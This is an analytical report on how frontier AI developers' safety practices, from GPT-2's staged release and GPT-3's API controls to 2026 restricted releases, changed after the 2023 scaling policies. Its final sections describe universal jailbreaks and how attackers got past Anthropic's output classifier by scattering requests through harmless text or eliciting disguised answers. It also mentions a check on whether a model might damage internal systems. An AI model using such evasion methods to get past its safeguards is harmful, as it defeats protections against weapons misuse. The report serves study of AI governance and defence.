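# Frontier AI developers' safety practices before and after the first scaling policies of 2023

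## What the scaling policies were and how to tell a new practice from an old one

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of the day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Between September 2023 and May 2024, each of the three published a scaling policy, a document that ties the training or release of more capable models to tests of what the models can do and to protections against the harm they might cause. The name comes from the earliest one, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 19 September 2023. "Scaling" is the industry's word for making models more capable, largely by training them with more computing power. Later documents of this kind have other titles, and "safety framework" is the general name for all of them.

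Much of what these documents require predates them. Before September 2023, developers had already held back models they thought risky, limited who could use them, brought in outside experts to attack them, and reviewed releases internally. Readers therefore can't tell from a scaling policy alone whether a practice was new in 2023 or already in use at the company.

### What a scaling policy contains

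The idea came from METR, a non-profit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, describes five parts of a good policy. The developer states its limits, meaning the observations about dangerous abilities that would make further scaling unsafe. It also states which protections the risks call for, how it will catch early warning signs, and what it will do if they appear. The fifth part is accountability, which covers how the developer makes sure that it keeps these commitments and that others can verify this.

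Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2023) filled in this outline with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of required safeguards loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as filtering its outputs or protecting its weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model. Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its current model, at ASL-2. It reserved the stricter ASL-3 for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running on their own. It defined a catastrophe as something on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a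 model.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance by the developer, at which a model requires stronger safeguards. To find out whether a model is near a threshold, the developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something that could cause grave harm, such as help to make a biological weapon. In an if-then commitment, the developer promises that if a model reaches the threshold, it will have given safeguards in place or pause work until they are. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, calls these commitments a key part of safety frameworks.

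The policies also assign responsibility to particular people and groups. Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, who reports every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. It also required the board's approval for any change to the policy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes recommendations, the chief executive (or someone the chief executive picks) decides, and the board may reverse the decision.

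### From GPT-2 to twelve frameworks

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word of a text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019) the company said it would publish only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. It called the decision an experiment. That May it published a somewhat larger version and named the approach staged release, which means publishing a model in steps, with time between them to study the effects.

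In June 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access through an API, which lets customers send text to the model and get text back. This API-gated access lets the developer monitor, limit or end a customer's use. OpenAI (2020) said it chose an API partly because it could respond to misuse more easily. It also said that sales would help pay for its research and that few outsiders could run such large models anyway, so the API was not purely a safety measure.

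GPT-4 followed in March 2023 after months of external red-teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model do harmful things so that the developer can find its faults before release. In July, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Anthropic published its scaling policy on 19 September, and OpenAI published its framework on 18 December. Google DeepMind's followed on 17 May 2024. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented it in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* as a complement to Google's existing safety practices.

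That same month, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of their own. The number of companies with published frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, according to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Some depart from the 2023 pattern. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve and protection of model weights in eleven, but capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework, for instance, deals more with matters such as insecure code and illegal discrimination than with catastrophic risks.

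The documents also keep changing, so a statement about "Anthropic's policy" means little without a date. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of it, from 1.0 to 3.4. The latest is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July 2026. Its main chapters cover a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review, and the ASLs have moved to an appendix. Google DeepMind (2025) revised its framework in September 2025 and added another kind of capability level in April 2026.

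### Where "before" ends

The natural dividing line between practices before and after the policies is 19 September 2023. The baseline is what developers demonstrably did before that day.

The choice matters most for GPT-4, because people easily remember its testing as happening alongside the policies. The dates in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* show that the testing came first. The model finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it that month. More than 50 took part, from fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk. The Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of ARC Evals, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, six months before any scaling policy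 existed, so this work should not be counted as a result of the policies.

The idea of a scaling policy and some of the tests involved predate the first published policy. ARC Evals helped test GPT-4 and then supplied the ideas behind Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic (2023) thanked it in the announcement for originating the approach. Before it published version 1.0, Anthropic had also tested a model similar to Claude 2 for biological risks and worked with the Alignment Research Center on tests of autonomy. The baseline therefore marks the day a developer first publicly committed to such a scheme.

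Using one date for every company also has a drawback. OpenAI had no framework of its own for another three months and Google DeepMind had none for another eight, so a practice that Google began in early 2024 comes after the baseline but before Google had a policy. This gap matters a good deal when deciding what caused a practice, though it hardly affects whether the practice counts as old or new.

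### Four verdicts and five questions

A comparison across the baseline can end in one of four verdicts:

- Continued: the same activity as before.
- Made formal: the same activity, now with a written trigger and a named decider.
- Extended: the same activity with wider reach or higher demands.
- New: an activity with no earlier counterpart.

We can tell a new practice from an old one by asking five questions. The most obvious is whether anyone followed the practice before September 2023. If someone did, it is not new, even if it later got a new name.

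The number of developers that followed a practice also matters. Most of the famous early cases (GPT-2, the GPT-3 API, GPT-4) come from OpenAI, so they can't be assumed to represent the industry. A practice that spread from one developer to ten has been extended, even if the original developer changed nothing.

Another way to tell a new practice from an old one is to check whether a written rule triggered it or managers decided each time. In May 2019 OpenAI listed what it had weighed before it released the larger GPT-2, including how easily different users could produce coherent text with it, how soon others were likely to copy it and how much demand there was for good uses. It didn't say what level of any of these would decide the release. Under OpenAI's framework of December 2023, the company scores each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and may deploy only models that score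 medium or below once safeguards are in place. This rule existed before the models it would apply to, though the scoring is debatable and OpenAI itself called its first thresholds speculative.

A rule is worth less if the person who wants to launch the product can set it aside, so it matters who can overrule a decision. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the company's leaders can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which has no power to block them, and only the board can overrule them. In version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the leaders may approve or reject the group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. This arrangement has a named decision-maker, as "made formal" requires, but not an independent one.

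The newer practices do worst on whether outsiders could check them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that there were few outside assessments of compliance, partly because companies publish little and no standard audit exists. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, five large developers had since published fuller frameworks, though these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

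More than one verdict can apply to the same practice. In 2023, Anthropic promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model unless world-class experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. Expert attacks on models were already familiar by then. The promise made this practice formal by putting it under a written rule, and more demanding by requiring the model to withstand the attacks.

### The model report as a trial case

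When developers release a model, they often publish a report on its abilities, limits and tests. This report is usually called a model card, or a system card if it also covers risks and the safeguards around the model. Publishing these reports is a small practice and a convenient one for trying out the questions.

At least two developers, though probably not all, published model or system cards before the first scaling policies of 2023. OpenAI referred its API customers to a model card for GPT-3 in 2020 and published a system card for GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic issued a model card for Claude 2 before it wrote its scaling policy.

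A written rule requiring model cards is easier to find after the baseline. In its policy, Anthropic committed to publishing a card for each significant new model, covering capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses. The GPT-4 card contains no such rule for later models. But Anthropic's commitment may be slightly older than its policy, because the company noted that its ASL-2 deployment measures, which include model cards, overlapped substantially with the White House commitments of July 2023.

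Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had to make sure that the company kept its commitments and report any failure to the board. But Anthropic promised to share its evaluation results only "where possible", and did not say who would decide what was possible. Outsiders can immediately tell whether a developer has published a system card, but it is much harder for them to tell what the card leaves out. OpenAI acknowledged that the GPT-4 card was not comprehensive and that the company had chosen its examples to illustrate particular problems.

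On this evidence, Anthropic formalized the model report in September 2023. OpenAI continued an existing practice, since in December 2023 it listed system cards, along with red-teaming and refusals, among the processes it already had. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues had described such reports as common practice, so their use had also spread. Only the reports themselves can show whether their contents became more demanding.

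### Why the early record is uneven

The comparison relies on documents, and developers produced fewer of them before 2023 than after. In the earlier period they seldom wrote down how they made safety decisions, and when they did, it was often afterwards. Most of what the public knows about GPT-4's testing comes from a system card published about seven months after the testing began. OpenAI described what it had learned about misuse of its API in an essay written after two years of running it. GPT-2 is unusually well documented for 2019 because OpenAI wanted to start a debate about publication, and it published a follow-up that August with a timeline of its releases. A company that quietly delayed a model that year would have had no reason to publish a similar record.

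So a missing document is poor evidence of a missing practice, even after the baseline. When METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, six of them, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but had not published a framework for severe risks. These gaps do not show that the six had run no tests, or that IBM did nothing before it wrote the summary.

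This biases the comparison towards calling practices new, because an old practice that nobody recorded looks the same as one that did not exist. A document dated before September 2023 can prove that a practice is old, but the lack of one cannot prove that it is new. The verdict "new" is better supported when the company itself described something as an addition. OpenAI, for example, said that it was augmenting its existing processes with three "safety baselines": tighter security for high-risk models, a limit on which models it would deploy, and a limit on which it would develop further. Even these statements need some caution, because a company announcing a safety policy has an interest in making both the additions and the existing processes look extensive.

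## Withholding models and releasing them in stages

Before the scaling policies, a developer that thought a model too risky to publish could keep it in-house, or release it in stages and watch what happened. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and documented the process in detail, which makes it a good case to compare with later releases.

### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. The larger versions wrote more coherent text, and OpenAI expected this to make them more useful to spammers and propagandists, so it released the versions from smallest to largest over nine months. OpenAI's report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes the sequence.

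| Month in 2019 | Version released | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | The report, and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a detector for GPT-2's text |

In February OpenAI already knew that other researchers could build the same model. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. It promised to return to the subject in six months but did not commit to releasing the larger versions. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis on how AI laboratories share their research, Shevlane notes that the plan looked at first like a partial release and became a staged one only with the May update. Shevlane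 describes the result as a feedback loop, in which the laboratory watches how people use a small version and uses what it learns in deciding what to do with the next.

To learn more between releases, OpenAI gave four research groups early access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied whether people believed fake news written by GPT-2. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon studied bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after someone had trained the model further on specialised material. Under the contract, partners could use the model only for agreed research and could not pass it on. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and send it any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety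 grounds.

OpenAI's staff also looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They sorted possible abusers into three tiers: people with little skill, people who could program well enough to build a tool such as a spam generator, and well-funded groups such as state hackers. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who understood little about machine learning, but it had declined by mid-May, and they saw no clear sharing of malicious code. This is fair evidence about the two lower tiers but almost none about state hackers. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that such groups are hard to observe and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting them.

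Detection mattered because fake text does less harm if software can reliably spot it. A simple detector that OpenAI published in May was right 88% of the time on the smallest version's text and 74% on the largest version's, where guessing would score 50%. By November, a better detector was right about 95% of the time on the largest version's text.

The Cornell study, run by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, came closest to measuring how each increase in GPT-2's size affected readers' ratings of its stories. OpenAI generated 300 news stories with each of three versions of the model, all continuing the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. Kreps and McCain then asked 200 people per version to rate how believable, accurate and clear a story was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the version with 355 million parameters averaged 6.07, the one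 with 774 million averaged 6.72 and the one with 1.5 billion averaged 6.91. The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain presumed it would be with more respondents.

OpenAI said that this small gain made it more inclined to release the full model. The weakness in this argument is that it compares the full model only with the version already public. Credibility rose more between the May and August versions, and OpenAI had released the August version two months before Kreps and McCain wrote up these scores. A developer that compares each model only with its last release may find every increase small, even when the total increase is large.

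### No finding that would have stopped the release

OpenAI never said in advance what result would lead it to withhold the next version of GPT-2. It came closest in August 2019, when it wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to release the largest version. It did not specify which findings or how much malicious use would do so.

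Some of the later evidence weighed against release. The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing and showed that it could then produce consistent propaganda for each ideology. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, and in November it acknowledged that 95% was too low for a detector to work alone. OpenAI still released the model. It had reasons to do so, including the Cornell scores and the lack of strong evidence of misuse, and a sensible person could have made the same choice. But nobody outside OpenAI could tell what evidence would have led it to decide otherwise.

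Each step also made it harder to justify withholding the rest. Solaiman and colleagues argued that once OpenAI had described the model and released smaller versions, secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, since motivated people could reproduce the rest. They had also found it difficult to weigh harms and benefits before publication, and called for principled frameworks for such decisions. The scaling policies of 2023 were one response. The link is partly personal, since Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped write the February announcement, later co-founded Anthropic.

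### Copies and critics

As Shevlane points out, the plan could work only if the other laboratories able to build a similar model also held back, and GPT-2 was not very expensive to build. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, though none had yet published a copy of the full-size model.

Two student projects tested how well this restraint would hold. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model of the same size and said he would publish it. The project took him about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of cloud computing, according to an online discussion of his essay *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. After talking with other researchers, he decided not to publish. His copy also performed poorly. On one standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's model 109.47. In a follow-up post, *Addendum*, Leahy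 guessed that his model was less dangerous than even the smallest version OpenAI had released.

In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published a 1.5 billion parameter copy of GPT-2 that performed about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tried. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and stressed that the two students had no earlier experience with language models. They argued that many people could do the same, and that large models were the best available tool for detecting text written by other large models.

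Because OpenAI withheld the full model, the public had no good copy of it for about six months. Leahy's failure to reproduce GPT-2 suggests that copying it took more than the right hardware, and his decision not to release his own model suggests that persuasion had some effect. But a single capable group that disagreed with OpenAI's policy could undermine it by releasing a copy.

Some critics of the decision accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, an accusation a former OpenAI intern was already discussing that March in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing the hints up. Others thought the secrecy hindered research. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model did more to slow work on countermeasures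 than to slow copying. Shevlane writes that many researchers believed they could have helped identify GPT-2's risks by studying it. But OpenAI relied more on its own monitoring, and put limiting the model's spread ahead of giving researchers access when the two conflicted.

OpenAI also had defenders. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded its intent. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good for a model so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. OpenAI made a similar argument in November. It acknowledged that other developers had released larger models since August, and said it was finishing the plan anyway to give developers of future powerful models a "test case of a full staged release process".

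That reply is a substantial concession. By November the last stage could hardly have prevented anyone from obtaining anything dangerous, so it was useful mostly as practice. Whether the company was seeking publicity is harder to settle, because a sincere warning and a stunt would have begun with the same announcement. The months of work that followed are some evidence that it wanted more than attention, since it had little need to negotiate contracts with four research groups for publicity alone.

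The fear about GPT-2 proved premature. Discussing an essay by Clark in *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) noted that anyone could now train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20. Clark, looking back, compared the decision to trading in financial markets, where people can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

### Other models held back before September 2023

Several groups followed OpenAI's example within months. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute built GROVER, a model that could write and detect fake news. In May 2019 they described it but held back the large versions, while giving other researchers early access. Rowan Zellers, its lead developer, wanted someone other than a model's developer to make such decisions, and suggested in *Why We Released Grover* (2019) that reviewers in the research community could study the code from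 a smaller model and vote on whether to release a larger one. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, held back a large conversational model based on GPT-2. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator no bigger than the public versions of GPT-2 and GROVER.

By the early 2020s the larger companies often did not release their models at all. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman surveyed prominent models from 2018 to 2022 and arranged the ways of releasing them on a six-level scale. Solaiman had led OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and by then worked at Hugging Face.

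| Level | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access to the model | DeepMind's Gopher, Google's Imagen |
| Staged | Access that widens in steps | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through a website or app | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| API | Use through their own software, over the internet | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Everything, including the training data | GPT-J, BLOOM |

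Solaiman found that closed and limited releases of language models became more common after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be released more openly, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Google and DeepMind accounted for the most closed systems. OpenAI most often chose an option between open and closed, such as offering GPT-3 through an API.

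Developers keep models closed to protect trade secrets and stay ahead of competitors as well as for safety, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies just from seeing that a model is closed. This trend therefore doesn't show that developers became more cautious. Solaiman acknowledges that powerful models may need more thought and stronger safeguards before release, but also points to the number of large companies that could now afford to build such models and keep them private. The survey is not exhaustive, but it is good evidence that frontier developers commonly withheld models before 2023, though only weak evidence of why they did so.

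Anthropic's essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, says the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic began to offer Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Although OpenAI had worried about what people would do with GPT-2 and Anthropic about how competitors would respond to Claude, both companies treated release as less risky once others had caught up.

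In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by letting people use the model on the company's servers before it published the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later. Staged release therefore depends on protecting the weights from theft, as OpenAI and its partners had managed to do in 2019.

### Restricted releases in 2026

In two prominent cases from 2026, developers gave reasons other than capability thresholds for withholding models. This suggests that the scaling policies had not turned withholding into a rule.

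Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not make it generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers, without human help. Mythos Preview found such flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The same ability could help defenders repair software or criminals break into it. Anthropic therefore gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used the model only for cybersecurity.

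Anthropic added in a footnote that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements," although this sounds like the kind of case developers wrote scaling policies for. Under that policy, it had assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, from a model that acts against its developer's intentions, and from the automation of research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It reported its tests of hacking ability in a separate chapter.

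People disagreed about what the footnote meant. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* offered two readings. The pessimistic one was that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous model. The other was that Anthropic had limited the release because it had found a specific threat, different from the general danger of an overly powerful AI. On either reading, the policy did not require Anthropic to hold back the model, and the company did so on its own judgement, much as OpenAI had in 2019.

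Anthropic also used stages inside the company. Before letting staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems. It had never run such a check before. Widespread internal use began on 24 February, about six weeks before the public announcement.

Anthropic later released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacked the relevant safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners. Unlike GPT-2, which the public received in full in 2019 after a wait, Fable 5 was available to the public at once, but without some of the model's abilities. Anthropic did not present it as a step towards a full release.

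OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed in June 2026. The day before the launch, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict the model to government-approved partners. According to Axios, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI previewed the model to around 20 companies on 26 June.

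OpenAI confirmed in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting the preview at the government's request. It said it did not believe this kind of process should become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. It also said that Sol, the most powerful of the three GPT-5.6 models, did not cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

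Besides the government's request, OpenAI cited its own judgement about risks below the threshold. It wrote that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, and that it was adding stronger safeguards and releasing the model in phases because of this uncertainty and the jump in the model's abilities. The government's request probably explains more about the form of the preview than OpenAI's own judgement does. OpenAI plainly disliked the arrangement, and it released the model broadly on 9 July, two days after Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved a wide launch.

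The preview lasted 13 days, compared with nine months for GPT-2. OpenAI planned to use it to test whether its safeguards stopped misuse without blocking legitimate work, and customers could report problems with them within days. Harms that took longer to appear would be harder to find. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

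A government can also force a developer to withdraw a model. In the same month, Anthropic took two of its models offline in response to a government order, which it disputed. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with GPT-5.6, whose limits OpenAI described as voluntary. That description is debatable, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

### Verdict: continued and extended

Developers withheld models and released them in stages both before and after the first scaling policies of 2023. In 2026, as in 2019, company leaders judged that wide access to a new model would be risky and chose a smaller audience, without saying beforehand what evidence would change their minds. In 2019 OpenAI released the smaller versions of GPT-2 to the public first and let a few research partners use the larger ones. Anthropic has since extended the practice by giving the public and trusted partners the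 same model with different safeguards, and by delaying wide use of a model by its own staff while it checked for risks.

The frameworks set written rules for withholding models, such as OpenAI's 2023 rule against deploying models that stayed above medium risk. But Anthropic said that its policy had not required it to restrict Mythos Preview, and OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had stayed below the critical threshold for cybersecurity. These two cases show that developers still restrict important releases for reasons outside their written rules. Thresholds may still have held back other models, since the public may never learn about a model that fails a company's internal test. The only new element is the US government's request before a launch, which did not come from the scaling policies.

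## Controlling access through an API and filtering misuse

Once OpenAI had published GPT-2 in full, it could not control who used the model or for what. Customers used GPT-3 through an API, so every request passed through OpenAI's computers. This let the company approve customers one by one, set rules for what they built, and cut off anyone who broke those rules. It could also cap the number of requests a customer sent, which made bulk spam harder to produce, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and search logs of use for abuse.

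OpenAI had all of these controls years before the first scaling policy. The filters have changed the most since then. Anthropic rebuilt its own in 2025 to stop people from getting help with biological and chemical weapons.

### OpenAI's rules for GPT-3

OpenAI opened the API in June 2020 as a private beta with a waiting list. By September it was also reviewing each product that a customer built on the model before the product could go live. Reviewers considered who would use the product, how risky it was, how the customer planned to deal with misuse, and how open-ended the product was. A tool that writes unlimited text on any subject would suit a propagandist much better than one that writes short texts on a single topic and has a person check them. In its review form, OpenAI told developers to expect a decision within about two business days and warned that it did not approve every product.

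By March 2021 customers had built more than 300 applications with GPT-3, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. OpenAI dropped the waiting list that November, which OpenAI (2021) attributed to progress on safeguards, including models that followed instructions better and a free content filter for developers. It still reviewed applications before launch and prohibited customers from knowingly generating nine kinds of content, including hate, political campaigning, spam and malware. It also prohibited adult content because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

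OpenAI improved its filter in August 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI improves its AI-powered content filter and makes it free to use* (2022). OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* describes a set of classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories. The categories included sexual, hateful and violent text and text that promoted self-harm, but not help with biological weapons.

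OpenAI then relaxed its review of applications. *New Open AI App Review Process*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes an October 2022 notice that developers who followed the rules no longer had to wait for approval. One developer in the thread worried about spending months on a product and learning only after launch that it broke a rule. In its new form, OpenAI asked developers to attach an ID for each end user to their requests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, the company removed the review in March 2023, which it said better automated monitoring had made possible.

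Six months before the first scaling policy, OpenAI was approving less in advance than it had in 2020. It is hard to say whether this made misuse easier. A reviewer sees only a customer's plans, while monitoring can detect what people do with a product, but only after they have started. In a policy notice quoted in another forum thread, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, OpenAI predicted that monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and cause developers less friction. Its March announcement gave no figures to support this.

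### What OpenAI learned, and what three companies agreed

OpenAI had expected people to misuse GPT-3 mainly for political disinformation. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of actors with a much wider range of aims, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). Some used the model to advertise dubious medical products, and others used it to role-play racist fantasies.

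Early on, OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's texts because past propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study found that the cap had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater danger. OpenAI also admitted that it had been slow to deal with some kinds of abuse because it had no clear policy on them.

The essay is good evidence that a developer with an API can learn from misuse and change its rules, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2 once it had published the model. It is much weaker evidence of how much misuse occurred, because OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected.

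In June 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published joint principles in *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). The companies asked providers to ban harmful uses and to enforce the ban with measures such as rate limits, content filters, approval of applications and monitoring. They also asked providers to test their models, document known weaknesses and share what they learned about misuse. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft each contributed a statement of support.

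By mid-2022, six companies had endorsed the main API controls, at least on paper. But the misuse that the principles named was spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign), and the principles set no level of danger at which a provider would have to do more.

The API was also OpenAI's product, and the controls often helped the business. OpenAI noted in its 2022 essay that rate limits meant to curb spam also helped customers control their spending. Customers strongly preferred its InstructGPT models, which it had developed for research on making AI follow people's intentions. Dropping the waiting list and the review also helped the business by letting customers in faster.

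OpenAI's safety and commercial interests coincided so often during the GPT-3 years that it is hard to tell what the company would have given up for safety alone. Anthropic's 2025 filters are a better test of a developer's willingness to do so because they raised the cost of running the model and blocked some legitimate requests.

### The ASL-3 deployment standard

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It called this a precaution because it could no longer rule out through testing that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic concentrated first on biological weapons. ASL-3 has a security standard, which protects the weights, and a deployment standard, which governs how people use the model.

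The deployment standard requires Anthropic to make a model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the company had in mind an attacker without expert knowledge, who would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. Getting them would require a universal jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards that works on most questions in a subject. In 2025 anyone could find such jailbreaks online for most models.

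Anthropic aimed to make universal jailbreaks hard to find and quick to fix. It did not try to block every path to a weapon, and acknowledged that someone could read its policy as requiring more. It expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on at most 10 to 20% of days.

Under ASL-2, Anthropic already trained its models to refuse harmful requests, used automated detection, and paid for reports of universal jailbreaks. For ASL-3 it added classifiers that check conversations as they happen and stop the model if it starts to give dangerous help. Slower, more powerful classifiers look through conversations afterwards for attacks that got past the first check. Outside researchers can earn between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and contractors watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.

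When Anthropic learns of a new attack, it can have a language model write many variations of it and retrain the classifier on them. In one test on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks, retraining on the first half cut the success rate of the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though deploying one could take days.

Customers with a legitimate need, such as some biologists, can apply to use a model without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic vets them by hand, checking whether the organisation is genuine and how well it protects its information. This resembles OpenAI's approval of customers in 2020, but for a much smaller group. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 describes a similar arrangement for hacking tools, in which customers need separate approval to use models for authorised security testing.

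### How the classifiers work

In January 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues) described Anthropic's method. The researchers began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permits content on high-school chemistry but forbids content on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote example requests and answers for each category. The researchers translated and reworded these examples, disguised some with known jailbreak techniques, and trained two classifiers on the results.

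One classifier checked the user's request, and the other checked the model's reply as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through. To cover a new danger, Anthropic could edit the list and retrain the classifiers.

This design was weak because the second classifier never saw the request. Attackers found ways to scatter a request through harmless-looking text, or to get a disguised answer that made sense only alongside the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads the reply together with the request.

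The single classifier took more compute, so they put a check called a probe in front of it. The probe uses numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no compute. In a trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to the classifier. For those conversations, the system combines the probe's and the classifier's scores to decide whether to block the reply.

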